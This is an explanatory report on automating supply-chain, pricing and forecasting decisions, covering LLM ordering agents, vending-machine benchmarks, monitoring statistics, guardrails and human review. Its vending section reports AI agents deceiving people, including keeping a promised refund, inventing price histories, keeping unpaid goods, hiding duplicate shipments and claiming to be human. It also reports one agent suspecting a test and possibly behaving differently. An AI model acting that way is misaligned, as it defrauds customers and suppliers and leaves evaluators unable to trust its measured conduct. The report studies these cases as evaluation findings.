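A language model can give different answers to the same question. In a supply chain, a slightly larger order in week 3 changes the stock in week 5, which changes the next order and the supplier's order after that. With Qwen-3 4B, the differences between runs grew over time and from the retailer to the factory, and they appeared even when customers bought exactly four units every week. Long and colleagues tried taking the most common of 10 or 100 answers for each order, but the runs varied just as much. They conclude that the model had no stable ordering rule, so it repeated the same kinds of mistake however often they asked.

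Two studies from November 2026 disagree about whether newer agents amplify swings in demand. Amar (2026), in *MANGO Arena*, tested three small models in a similar four-company game. The variance of the retailers' orders was 7 to 25 times that of customer demand, and the variance of orders at the far end of the chain was 13 to 179 times that of customer demand. With a standard ordering formula, the ranges were 6 to 7 times for the retailers and 41 to 120 times at the far end. Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Sol. In normal weather, these agents' orders varied less than customer demand at all four companies.

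Some of this contrast comes from the demand. Customers in Amar's game bought 12 units a period, give or take 3. One typical retailer ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units. If every number from 9 to 15 was equally likely, those orders had about 23 times the variance of demand. In Joo and colleagues' study, customers bought anything from 0 to 8 units a day. If Amar's demand had varied as much relative to its average, the same orders would have had only about 1.5 times its variance. Joo and colleagues also told every agent the exact range of demand, while in Amar's game only the retailer saw a forecast.

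The newer agents ordered steadily, but their supply chains still cost more than one run by a simple formula tuned for normal weather. Terra's cost 4% more, Sol's 16%, Opus's 44% and Sonnet's 77%. The gaps were largest for Opus and Sonnet mainly because they held more stock. All four chains cost less than one run by a rule that imitates human players.

Joo and colleagues then warned the agents of a typhoon that had a 50% chance of closing the importer's port for three days. Orders took four days to arrive, so only those placed in the first two days of the warning could arrive before the closure. The best simple rule was for the importer alone to add half the expected shortage to its stock, which saved a little on average. The warning raised the average cost of all four agent-run chains, from an increase of 17 units for Terra to 169 for Sonnet, but only the increases for Opus and Sonnet were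 clearly more than chance. In three of the four chains, the retailer and wholesaler also stocked up, which drew goods away from the importer. Sonnet kept ordering extra goods while the port was closed, a mistake similar to one Alibaba's buyers had made during the lockdowns.

### A simulated year with a vending machine

Running a business also involves finding suppliers, setting prices and keeping track of money for months. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests an agent on these tasks by having it run a simulated vending machine. The agent researches products online, orders them by email and instructs a second agent to fill the machine, collect the cash and set prices.

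Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives an agent $500 and scores it on its bank balance after a simulated year. It adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds to the original benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.2 scored $3,591, Gemini 3 $5,478 and Claude Opus 4.6 $8,017, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. By September, GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 and GPT-6 Sol $14,428.

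A newer model doesn't always earn more. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $11,182 for the older Opus 5, though the difference is within Opus 5's margin of error of about $2,100. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that the stronger Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only twelfth in November. It bargained weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices.

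Agents continued to act dishonestly as profits rose. Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then kept the money. In the September tests, Opus 5.5 invented price histories when negotiating with suppliers, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments. The benchmark counts only the final balance, so it can reward such behaviour. A real company that did this would risk losing its suppliers or being sued.

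Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's result, but this is a calculation and not the score of an actual player. *MerchantBench* (Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models with human players in a simulated online shop. The best model ended the year with 27.3% of the assets that people accumulated on average. Stronger models have come out since those runs, so the gap may already be smaller. In *AutoVend* (2026), where one agent manages 20 vending machines and a shared warehouse, four of five models did worse than a rule-based program.

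### Project Vend

Anthropic and Andon Labs also put an agent in charge of a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes its instructions, which were to make a profit and not to order much more than the machine could hold, with a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) recounts that employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and that it once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic said it would not hire the agent, and blamed some of the failures on the set-up and others on the model.

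In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave them customer records, better search and tools for managing stock. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Procedures and price checks helped more than pressure on the agent, according to newsmode's *Project Vend*, a summary of Anthropic's account. Customers could still manipulate the agent, and it still made legal errors, according to The Decoder. It is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from better tools, because Anthropic kept changing the set-up and there was no clean break between the phases.

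### Faults in the model and faults in the set-up

Researchers can separate the effect of the model from the effect of its instructions by changing one and keeping the other fixed. Joo and colleagues gave all four models the same instructions, and Sonnet lost about ten times as much from the typhoon warning as Terra did, so that difference comes mainly from the models. The instructions showed every agent the goods already on order, but Sonnet gave them little weight when choosing its next order.

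In the Beer Game, Long and colleagues reduced the same fault both by training the model and by limiting its spending. Training Qwen-3 4B on simulated games cut its average cost by 40% and the variation between runs from 26% to 13%. Giving the original model a spending limit cut the cost by 22% and the variation to 12%, although elsewhere they report a saving of only 3% from a budget limit with this model. Whether to blame an unreliable model or a set-up that let it spend without limit is therefore partly a matter of choice. The spending limit was twice the total customer demand, which the researchers knew in advance but a real company would have to forecast.

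Training worked only when it used information from the whole chain. When Long and colleagues trained a separate model for each company on that company's own costs, the chain did worse than it had with the untrained model. Independent companies rarely share their costs, so they might have to rely on limits instead.

Some apparent mistakes came from technical failures rather than the model's judgement. In the first round of Amar's tests, 22 of the 288 requests to one model failed because its answer exceeded the permitted length. The simulation recorded each failure as an order of zero and a broken rule. A real ordering pipeline with the same fault could let a shelf run empty because a server hadn't replied.

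Amar fixed the recording and repeated the games, but chance still made a large difference. In two runs of GPT-6 Luna with the same demand and no failed requests, the variance of the last company's orders was 8 times that of demand in one run and 134 times in the other. With only three demand sequences for each condition, a fire at the supplier appeared to have almost no effect on the swings in Luna's factory orders in the first round, but appeared to make them about six times as large in the second.

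### Real suppliers and customers

Simulations are cheap to repeat. Amar's whole pilot cost less than $1 in model fees, so a company could run thousands of games before trusting an agent with real orders. If an agent makes a disastrous order in one game out of 1,000, there is a 97% chance that it won't happen in 30 games, but it will almost certainly happen at least once in 5,000. Researchers can also replay the same demand with and without a storm, which is impossible in a field experiment.

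The simulated storm, however, behaves as its designers decided. Joo and colleagues based theirs on past typhoons, but their simulated supply chain has only one port and a factory with unlimited capacity. Real importers might use another port, and a real factory might run out of parts. An agent that copes with every simulated shock could still fail when a supplier changes its product codes, if nobody simulated that change.

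An agent may also behave differently when it suspects a test. 新智元 reported that Claude Fable 5.2 recalled details from a paper about the vending benchmark and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were test questions. It was partly right, since the benchmark does include bankrupt suppliers and refund demands. Its low score may reflect this suspicion as well as its business skills, and it might trade more boldly, or more carelessly, with suppliers it believed to be real.

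Agents have done worse with real customers than with simulated ones. In a trial at a newspaper's office, one agent ran a vending kiosk with $1,000 while a second acted as its chief executive. Futurism reports that the first agent bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. People also remain available to help in such trials. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real vending machines whose agents made all the business decisions, but staff could help with ordering and restocking when an agent asked.

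Andon Labs has since begun *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test in which agents invent businesses and run them with real money. In early December 2026, the examples on the test's page had each made between zero and four sales and lost between $18 and $503. These results don't contradict the profits in the simulated year, because new businesses often lose money at first and inventing one is a different task from restocking a machine.

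## Automatic monitoring and limits on what the system may do

A company that can't have a person approve every decision can use other software to monitor the pipeline. This software can raise an alarm, block a decision that breaks a fixed limit, or stop the pipeline. It can keep up with any number of decisions, but its designers have to specify in advance what counts as a fault.

Some checks can run before a decision takes effect, while others have to wait for the outcome. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for forecasting pharmaceutical sales, starts measuring accuracy only once the sales figures are final. If the forecast is 80 units and customers buy 100, but only 80 of those sales have been recorded so far, the error appears to be zero.

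| Point in the pipeline | What software can check | When |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Missing, duplicated, late or impossible records; changed units | Before the forecast |
| Forecasts | Impossible values, sudden jumps, missing weeks | Before the decision |
| Forecasts | Lasting bias; how often outcomes fall inside the stated range | After final sales figures |
| Decisions | Size of the change, total spending, feasibility | Before execution |
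| Results | Revenue, stockouts, backlog | Hours to months later |

### Inputs

Many input checks are simple counts and comparisons. A program can compare the number of records that arrived overnight with the usual number, reject negative stock figures, and flag a supplier's switch from single items to boxes of 12. *Phorecaster365* also checks which products the forecasts cover. A check like that could have shown Amazon that white socks had no forecast.

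Wrong stock records are harder to find because they often look plausible. Phantom inventory is stock that is in the records but not in the shop, for example because of theft or mistakes at the till. The software therefore doesn't reorder, and the shelf stays empty. According to *Big Data–Supply Chain Management Framework for Forecasting* (2023), inaccurate stock records are too high about half the time.

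Software can look for phantom inventory by flagging products that are recorded as in stock but have stopped selling. If a product sells at random and averages three units a day, the chance of no sales is about 5% on any one day and about one in 8,000 for three days in a row. A product that averages one sale a month would have to go nine months without a sale to give an equally strong signal.

### Forecast bias

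The tracking signal is a simple automatic check for lasting bias:

tracking signal = sum of (actual − forecast) / average of |actual − forecast|.

Under a common rule of thumb, a tracking signal between −4 and +4 is acceptable. On the 90-customer flight, high-fare sales fall ten short of the forecast each time. After *n* flights, the sum of the errors is −10*n* and the average absolute error is 10, so the tracking signal is −*n*. It reaches −4 on the fourth flight, when revenue has fallen from $28,000 to $22,000 but hasn't reached its minimum of $18,000.

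The signal measures how consistent the errors are, not how large. Missing by one ticket in the same direction each time would also bring it to −4 on the fourth flight. It can reach −4 or +4 by chance alone, because the first four errors of an unbiased forecast all fall on the same side one time in eight.

Katz (2026), in *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?*, tested whether tracking signals identify good times to choose a new type of forecasting model. On 47,982 monthly data series, the software chose again whenever a smoothed signal crossed a limit, and at least every eight months. The forecasts were slightly more accurate than with a fixed eight-month schedule. But the alarms had led to about nine choices per series, and a fixed schedule with nine choices did equally well, so the timing of the alarms did not improve accuracy.

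The test left little room for improvement, because never changing the type of model raised the average error by only 0.87%. In further experiments, Katz added artificial changes to the data. Rebuilding the model at once worked best after an abrupt and lasting shift, but leaving it alone was better after a brief burst of unusual demand. When an alarm sounds, the company may not yet know which of the two has happened.

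CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a running total that raises an alarm when small errors add up. Write *z* for the latest error (actual minus forecast) divided by the usual standard deviation of the errors. The software keeps two totals, both starting at zero:

high total = the larger of 0 and (previous high total + *z* − *k*),

low total = the larger of 0 and (previous low total − *z* − *k*).

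It raises an alarm when either total exceeds a limit *h*. The allowance *k* makes the totals drift back to zero when the forecast is unbiased, and is usually half the shift that the company wants to detect. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, gives average waiting times for *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5. It compares them with a simpler rule that flags any single error of more than three standard deviations. For a product whose weekly sales vary with a standard deviation of 30 units, they are:

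| Forecast too low by | CUSUM | Single-error rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 units (false alarm) | 465 weeks | 370 weeks |
| 15 units | 38 weeks | 155 weeks |
| 30 units | 10 weeks | 44 weeks |
| 60 units | 4 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 90 units | 2.6 weeks | 2 weeks |

CUSUM detects small biases much sooner than the single-error rule, which is slightly faster for very large ones, so companies can run both. CUSUM still takes ten weeks to detect a bias of 30 units, while a planner with only the sales figures would take four weeks by the rule of thumb. A monitor that repeats its test every week needs a stricter limit, or random variation would soon trigger a false alarm.

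CUSUM could miss the decline on the 90-customer flight. Suppose the airline has set it up for errors with a standard deviation of ten tickets. Each error of −10 adds 0.5 to the low total, which reaches only 3 after six flights. From the seventh flight on, the errors are zero and the total falls. The total never reaches the limit of 5, and it wouldn't reach a limit of 4 either, which is a common setting according to *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024).

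### Forecast ranges and drift

Software can also check whether outcomes fall inside the stated range as often as they should. If a range is meant to contain 80% of outcomes, it should contain about 40 out of 50, give or take 3. A count of 30 would be strong evidence that the range is too narrow. Pooling results from many products gives an answer sooner, but it can hide problems. If the range contains every outcome for half the products and only 60% for the rest, the average is still 80%.

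Censored demand distorts this check. The umbrella shop orders enough to cover demand with 80% probability, so its recorded sales never exceed the quantity ordered, however bad the forecast is. The shop should instead count how often it sells out, which should be about 20% of the time. Pedregal and Trapero's simulated store sold out far more often than intended, so this count would have exposed the problem even though the lost sales went unrecorded.

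Drift detectors compare recent data with older data, often before any outcomes are known. A popular one, the population stability index, sorts records into groups and adds up

(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

over all the groups. Companies commonly set the alarm at 0.2. If two product categories each made up half of sales, the index would pass 0.2 when one of them reached about 72%.

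In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) ran five drift detectors for 30 simulated days on census data that hadn't drifted. With 50 records a day, the population stability index raised a false alarm every day. With 100 records it raised one on 29 days, with 200 on fewer than two, and with 300 or more on none. The index used ten groups, so 50 records left an average of five in each, and chance alone changed each group's share of the records considerably. Another detector, maximum mean discrepancy, raised hardly any false alarms but missed nearly all the drift that Singh added in a second test.

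Requiring several detectors to agree can reduce false alarms. *DriftGuard* (Alam, Rahman and Sadeqa, 2026) tested a system that ran four detectors on retail sales data and raised an alarm when at least three agreed. It reports that the system caught 98% of the changes added to the data, with a median delay of five days and a false-alarm rate of 3%. The added changes were large, such as a sudden 20% drop in demand or a tripling of its variance, so slower changes in a real market may be harder to detect. Three of the four detectors also rely on forecast errors. On a flight where the spiral-down is complete, those errors are zero, so the system could never raise an alarm.

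*Phorecaster365* points out that forecasts may be no worse after a drift alarm, and that they may get worse even when the inputs haven't changed. Customers may respond differently to the same prices, for example because a competitor has opened nearby.

### Too many alarms

Even a low false-alarm rate creates a lot of work when a monitor checks many forecasts. If it checks 100,000 a day and wrongly flags 0.1% of them, staff receive 100 false alerts, which take almost 17 hours to investigate at ten minutes each. If another 20 forecasts really are faulty and the monitor catches them all, five out of six alerts are still false. The CUSUM settings above, with one false alarm per 465 observations, would produce about 215 false alarms a day.

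With a higher alert threshold, the monitor sends fewer alerts but misses more faults. Suppose it flags individual errors above a certain size and the errors follow a normal distribution. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it has a 39% chance of catching a sudden shift of three standard deviations on the first day. Limiting false alarms to one a day across the same 100,000 forecasts would reduce that chance to 8%.

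Alternatively, the company can decide how many alerts its staff can handle and rank the cases. *Outlier detection in network revenue management* (Rennie, Cleophas and colleagues, 2021) proposes this for transport networks such as railways. The method groups connected sections of the network and gives analysts a ranked list of unusual booking patterns. If a festival raises bookings slightly on six sections of a line, the combined pattern can stand out even though no single section does. *Identifying and Responding to Outlier Demand in Revenue Management* (2019) found in simulations that early detection raises revenue if the company also adjusts the forecast accurately. A ranked list keeps the workload constant, but on a day with many faults, staff will not reach the ones ranked lowest.

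### Decisions and results

Software can check a decision's size and feasibility before it takes effect. Limiting the size of each change gives people time to notice a problem, but stopping a steady drift requires a limit on the value itself, such as a maximum price. For the textbook whose price reached $23.7 million, a 20% limit on weekly price changes would have slowed the rise from 52 days to about 68 weeks, while a maximum price of $200 would have stopped it within three days.

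Checks on single decisions miss faults that affect many decisions slightly. If an error raises 100,000 orders by 15% each, every order stays within a 20% limit, but the warehouse may run out of space. A company can catch this by also checking total spending and total volume. For a crew roster, software can check the legal limits and also replay the delays of past bad days to see how many shifts would be left uncovered. IndiGo's rosters, which ran at the limits of permissible duty periods, might have failed such a test.

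Results need to be checked separately from forecasts because a more accurate forecast doesn't always lead to a better decision. *Predictive and Prescriptive Performance of Bike-Sharing Demand Forecasts for Inventory Management* (2021) gives an example from bike sharing, where the operator needs to know the difference between how many bikes people take from a station and how many they return. Suppose the operator forecasts 50 of each. If people take 60 and return 60, both forecasts are off by ten, but the station has the right number of bikes. If they take 55 and return 45, both forecasts are off by five, but the station ends up ten bikes short.

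A backlog can be the most urgent result to monitor. In the crew-scheduling example, the team could make 100 repairs an hour, and a backlog of more than 500 grew by itself. If a storm added 200 repairs an hour, the backlog would pass 500 in under five hours. An alarm at 250 would give managers a little over two hours to cancel flights before the backlog reached 500.

### Comparison groups

A monitor switched on after the spiral-down has ended detects no problem, because the forecast errors are zero and revenue is steady at $18,000 a flight. To discover the loss, the airline needs an independent standard, such as a small group of flights that follow a different rule. If the airline chose one departure in 20 at random and always protected 60 seats on it, those flights would earn $28,000 each.

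Smaller differences take longer to find. Suppose revenue varies by $4,000 from flight to flight and the software's rule earns $500 less per flight than the alternative. The airline would need about 256 comparison flights to be reasonably sure of the difference. One daily route with one comparison flight in 20 would take 14 years to provide them, but 100 similar routes together would take less than two months. If the software's rule is better by 2% of revenue, keeping 5% of the flights on the other rule costs only 0.1% of revenue.

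The comparison can still mislead. Customers may avoid a comparison flight because a cheap seat is available two hours later, which would make the alternative rule look worse than it is. Both groups may also depend on the same faulty data, in which case both will go wrong and the comparison may not show it.

Statistical corrections can sometimes replace a comparison group. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) considers medical predictions that change how doctors treat patients, and so change the outcomes. One of its methods gives more weight to patients who received a treatment that was unlikely in their circumstances. This method first requires a separate study of how doctors respond to the predictions, and it depends on assumptions that nobody can verify. A fully automatic pipeline that always makes the same decision in the same circumstances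 has no unusual decisions to give more weight to.

### When a limit helps and when it hurts

*Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* analyses guardrails mathematically. In the simplest case, a person sets a cap, and the company uses whichever is smaller, the algorithm's decision or the cap. The loss from a decision is the amount by which it falls short of the best possible one. Then

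gain from the cap = average of (loss from the algorithm's decision − loss from the cap),

where cases in which the algorithm stays below the cap count as zero. A cap that is never below the best decision can't do harm, because whenever it applies it moves the decision closer to the best one. A cap below the best decision also blocks good decisions.

The best order for the umbrella shop is 130. Suppose the software orders 130 in 99% of cases, but a typing error turns the order into 1,300 in the other 1%.

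| Cap on the order | Average profit |
|---|---|
| None | $350.41 |
| 1,000 | $353.41 |
| 200 | $361.41 |
| 150 | $361.91 |
| 130 | $362.00 |
| 100 | $338.75 |

The ideal cap equals the best order, but nobody knows that number exactly. Setting the cap 20 umbrellas too high costs the shop nine cents on average, while setting it 30 too low costs $23.25 and leaves the shop worse off than having no cap. If the software is usually right and its rare errors are huge, a loose cap provides nearly all the benefit.

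If an algorithm gets closer to the best decision as it receives more data, a fixed guardrail eventually stops being useful. But *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* identifies three situations where guardrails can help no matter how much data the algorithm has.

The first is a competitor that the algorithm ignores. Suppose a petrol station's sales are 100 − 2 × its own price + its competitor's price. If the two stations have always changed their prices together, the data make customers seem less sensitive to price than they are, and the algorithm recommends a price of 50. If the competitor charges 33.33, the station earns 1,667. With a guardrail that matches any lower competing price, it earns 2,222, a third more. But the guardrail can also copy a competitor's mistake, so it needs a minimum price.

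The second situation is a wrong model of demand, for example a straight line where the true relationship is a curve. A manager can find the tested price that earned the most and limit the algorithm to prices between the tested prices on either side of it. In the paper's illustration, the best price is $4 and the manager's range is $4 to $6. The straight-line model recommends about $5.05, which is inside the range, so the guardrail does not change it and the company earns about 5% less than it could.

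The third problem is contaminated data. If 10% of past records are too high by 100 units, the forecast is too high by 10, and more data of the same kind won't correct it. If true demand never exceeds 150 units, capping the forecast at 140 or more never makes it worse, but a cap of 160 or more has no effect.

### Building inventory theory into a learned policy

Alibaba used knowledge of inventory management to shape how its software learns to order. *DeepStock* describes two methods. In one, a neural network sets a target stock level, and the software orders whatever is missing. In the other, the network chooses weights for recent and forecast demand, each over a short and a long period, plus a constant, and the software orders the weighted sum. Alibaba combined the two by using the weighted sum as the target stock level.

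The researchers trained several versions on 50,000 products from summer 2024 and tested them on 5,000 products from February to April 2025. The table compares the combined version with the others.

| What inventory theory contributes | Days ending out of stock | Average time in stock |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.1 percentage points more | 6.1 days longer |
| Target stock only | 6.0 points more | 6.5 days longer |
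| Demand weights only | 4.4 points more | 0.4 days shorter |

These results are for the training method that Alibaba later used. A competing method did much better than this one when neither used inventory theory, and it gained less from adding the theory. Each version had only ten rounds of tuning, at about a day each, so more tuning might have narrowed the gaps.

In live use, goods spent less time in stock, but the reduction was only 0.6 days for domestic products that rarely sell. Columbia Business School reports an estimated reduction of $50 million in inventory and over $1.8 million a year in capital costs.

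These structures, which Columbia Business School calls guardrails, make a huge order less likely but don't rule it out. According to *DeepStock*, the network could in principle learn to cancel them out, for example by setting an enormous target. A company would therefore still need a cap. The guardrails also don't protect against phantom inventory. If the target is 200 and the record wrongly shows 200 in stock, the software orders nothing. Alibaba has extended the software to all the stock it manages on the platform, so it has no products left on an older method for comparison.

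### Limits during a real shock

A limit based on past data can block the right response when the world changes. Suppose a shop that sells 100 bags of flour a week may raise its order by at most 20% a week, and demand doubles. Even if the software detects the change at once, it can order only 120 bags, then 144, then 173, so the shop misses 163 sales in three weeks. The same limit would be useful if demand had only appeared to double because of duplicated records, but it restricts orders equally in both cases. Zalando's weekly limit on price changes may have had a similar drawback, since the researchers suspected that managers' best overrides worked by exceeding it.

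A minimum level has the same weakness. If the airline never protected fewer than 50 seats, the 90-customer flight would keep earning $26,000 instead of falling to $18,000. But if all 90 customers were later willing to pay only $200, the minimum would leave 40 of them without a seat and cost the airline $8,000 a flight.

### Automatic pauses

An automatic pause stops decisions when a check fails. In manufacturing, operators often stop a process after a CUSUM alarm and restart it after making a correction. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* recommends restarting both cumulative sums at half the alarm limit to detect further shifts sooner. This reduces the average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 observations to 6.4, while false alarms become only slightly more frequent.

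Some factories skip the pause and let software correct the process by the estimated size of the error. Correcting a forecast this way can be dangerous. If the airline lowered each forecast on the 90-customer flight by another ten tickets to remove the bias, it would protect 20 fewer seats a flight instead of ten fewer. The correction would change the forecast but leave the real problem, the assumption about customers, in place.

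The harm from a pause depends on what happens in the meantime. A retailer can usually leave a price unchanged for a day or repeat last week's order, but an air traffic controller can't use yesterday's flight plans. Pausing only the suspicious decision does less harm than stopping the whole pipeline, if the fault is limited to that decision.

The number of alerts can help distinguish a single fault from a general one. If 100,000 independent checks produce an average of 100 false alarms a day, the daily count normally varies by about ten. A day with 200 alerts almost certainly has a common cause, and a company could set its software to stop everything when the count gets that high. During the hour of penny prices in 2014, thousands of products dropped to the same price, so a rule like this could have limited the losses. But a pandemic or a public holiday can also set off hundreds of alerts,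 and the rule would then stop the pipeline when demand was changing fastest.

### Backups built differently

A backup that runs the same software as the primary system protects against hardware failures but not software faults, as NATS found when both its systems halted on the same flight plan. A backup for forecasts can be very simple. In Katz's tests, the software used the value from the same month a year earlier whenever none of its models produced a result. This happened in at most 0.016% of cases, and no forecast was missing.

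Suppose the primary system fails on one day in 1,000 and the backup on one day in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail on one day in 100,000. But if a tenth of the primary's failures come from something that also disables the backup, such as a shared database, both fail on about one day in 9,000. Removing shared causes can therefore help more than making the backup more reliable.

Most backups are also somewhat less accurate, and a backup that a company never uses may have its own faults. An airline or retailer could test its backup and collect the missing comparison data by running the simple rule on its comparison group every day. Its staff would then know whether the backup works and how much worse its results are. This wouldn't have helped much in spring 2020, when complicated models and last year's sales were both poor guides to demand.

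## Human review and manual fallback

Software can hold back a suspicious order or stop a pipeline, but a person then has to decide what to do. A company with 100,000 forecasts a day can't have people read them all, so it has to choose where their time will do the most good. The table lists six ways of doing this and the kind of evidence behind each.

| Arrangement | Failure it should prevent | Support |
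|---|---|---|
| Exception review | A few very wrong decisions among thousands of good ones | Argument, with indirect evidence from studies of reviewers |
| Review before large or irreversible commitments | Errors that results reveal only after the money has gone | One company's account, and argument |
| Quarantine of a single bad record | One bad input that stops the processing of all the others | An investigation's finding and a test of older software |
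| Screening of overrides by predicted quality | People who replace good decisions with worse ones | A field experiment |
| Authority to stop the system | One fault that produces many wrong decisions | Argument |
| An early cut in the schedule | A backlog that grows faster than people can repair it | Investigations and arithmetic |

### When a review pays for itself

A review is worth its cost if

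chance of a disaster × chance that the reviewer catches it × loss averted > cost of the review,

where the chance of a disaster and the cost cover the same period. To take invented numbers, suppose a retailer pays $2,000 a day to have someone check its largest orders, and this reviewer has a 30% chance of catching an error that would lose $50 million. The review then saves an average of $15 million per such error. It pays if the error comes up more often than about once in 7,500 days, or roughly 20 years.

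The answer changes a lot with the assumptions, which are also invented:

| Change to the example | The review pays if the error comes more often than once in |
|---|---|
| None | 7,500 days |
| The reviewer's mistaken changes cost another $1,000 a day | 5,000 days |
| The reviewer notices only after half the money has gone | 3,750 days |
| The reviewer catches 3% of such errors instead of 30% | 750 days |

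A company can't tell from its own history how often such errors occur. If they occur independently and at a constant rate, a company that suffers one every 610 days on average still has a 5% chance of going five years without any. Ruling out a rate of one every 7,500 days with 95% confidence would take more than 60 years without such an error. Managers therefore have to estimate the frequency from near misses, other companies' failures and what they know about how the software could go wrong.

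Olavson uses similar reasoning at Google and calls it the return on human time. Fifty years ago, forecasters chose a method partly by how much computing time was worth spending. Computing is now cheap, and the scarce resource is the time of people who can question a forecast.

### Which decisions people should see

In exception review, reviewers see only the decisions that a rule flags, so the rule limits which errors they can catch. The most unusual decisions aren't always the most important. Suppose a monitor gives a $1,000 order a 40% chance of being wrong and a $500,000 order a 2% chance. If a wrong order wastes its full value, the expected losses are $400 and $10,000, so the reviewer should check the $500,000 order first, even though it is less likely to be wrong.

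Reviewers also need something to check a decision against, as the child-welfare hotline staff had in the calls and the original records.

None of the field experiments described earlier tested exception review directly. A company could test it by sending a random half of its smaller flagged orders to reviewers and letting the other half through. The difference in profit would show whether the reviewers' corrections gain more than their mistakes and salaries cost.

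When Google forecasts demand for server parts, internal customers propose a forecast and data scientists compare it with a statistical one. If the gap is large, the forecast can't go ahead until everyone understands the reason for it, which can take several planning rounds. Olavson reports that usually either everyone accepts that the customers know about something new, the data scientists remove past oddities from their model, or the two forecasts move closer together. Before this process existed, forecasts of the number of machines often differed by a factor of two during annual planning, and nobody was responsible for reconciling them.

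The people who approve Google's forecast have opposing interests. Customers suffer most from shortages, while finance staff worry about paying for excess capacity. This sensibly guards against the one-sided pressure that Fildes and Goodwin blamed for planners' overoptimistic forecasts. But Google also began forecasting computing load instead of individual components, so the review is not the only reason for the smaller safety stock.

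Human review before a large commitment is useful when the results will arrive too late to learn from. Google has to secure land, power and buildings for a data centre years ahead, but it can add the servers much later. Careful review is therefore worth more for the buildings than for the first server forecast, which Google can still change.

A threshold on the size of each decision would not have helped Zillow, because no single house was a large purchase for the company. Its risk came from thousands of purchases that relied on the same kind of forecast. Zillow could instead have required a review once it had bought, say, 1,000 houses whose resale prices it had not yet checked. Nobody has tested such a rule, and a reviewer in early 2021 might have approved more purchases because prices were rising.

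Screening overrides is the only arrangement in the table with experimental support, which comes from Zalando's trials. Because the screening relies on the company's own forecasts, it should not apply to the power to stop the system.

### Setting one bad record aside

On August 28, 2023, one flight plan stopped the automatic processing of all the others in the UK. The independent panel that reviewed the failure for the Civil Aviation Authority concluded that the system should have been designed to handle such data better, for example by quarantining it. Quarantining means that the software sets the bad plan aside for a person to handle and continues processing the rest.

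The manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, objected that the system must never lose a message. An airline may amend a plan it has filed, and the amendment can become corrupt if the original is missing. A quarantine could meet this objection by holding every message about the same flight until a person has dealt with the first one.

NATS also said that the error occurred before the software had finished the checks that would have removed the plan from the queue, and that the software could not determine whether the problem affected one plan or many. NATS considered a complete halt the safest response because it immediately set off an alarm and brought in an engineer.

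Not knowing how many plans are bad is a serious problem, because a fault in the software itself could corrupt every route. Counting the bad plans could solve much of this problem. Staff could enter about 60 plans an hour by hand, so the software could set aside the first few bad plans and halt only if the number approached what staff could handle. This suggestion is untested, but setting plans aside looks practical because NATS's tests showed that the program's 2018 version would have left only the Paris plan for staff to handle.

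Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have prevented the backup from receiving a plan that had just halted the primary system. That safeguard alone would probably have kept the backup running. NATS has since corrected the program and added a filter to the system that delivers the plans, so the same combination of route points should not halt the program again, though a different kind of bad plan still might.

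Quarantine is easier in a shop, where one order rarely depends on another. It doesn't help when the fault is in something all the records share. If a currency table is wrong, the software would either quarantine every imported product or, more likely, flag none of them.

### Who may stop the system

A person with authority to stop the system can limit a fault that produces many wrong decisions at once. Stopping is right when

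chance that the fault is real × further loss if the system continues > cost of the pause.

In another invented example, pausing price updates for an hour costs a retailer $5,000, while a real fault would lose $200,000 in that hour. Staff should stop the updates as soon as the chance of a fault exceeds 2.5%. At that threshold they would be wrong 39 times out of 40, so if managers reprimand them for false alarms, they will soon start waiting too long. When a pause costs millions, as it does in air traffic control, staff need much stronger evidence or a way to stop only part of the system.

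No study has compared companies that have stop authority with companies that don't, so the case for it rests on argument. Investigators have found, however, that unclear authority delays the response to a failure. At NATS, several managers made decisions jointly, and the panel listed the lack of one accountable incident manager among the reasons the repair took so long. NATS reached a similar conclusion and recommended considering a single manager for some incidents.

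People also have to feel safe using the authority. According to Ryan, a November letter about SMART from House Democrats raised reports of possible retaliation against FAA employees who had questioned the pace of the rollout. The allegations are unproven, but if they are true, other employees have a reason to keep quiet about faults.

### Cutting the schedule early

Cutting the schedule early keeps a backlog below the point where it grows by itself. US Airways cut its schedule late in December 2004, when it had too few baggage handlers at its Philadelphia hub while Comair was struggling with its storm. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General reports that operations in Philadelphia were in gridlock by 10 p.m. on December 23, and that 75 cartloads of bags were left over by 5 a.m.

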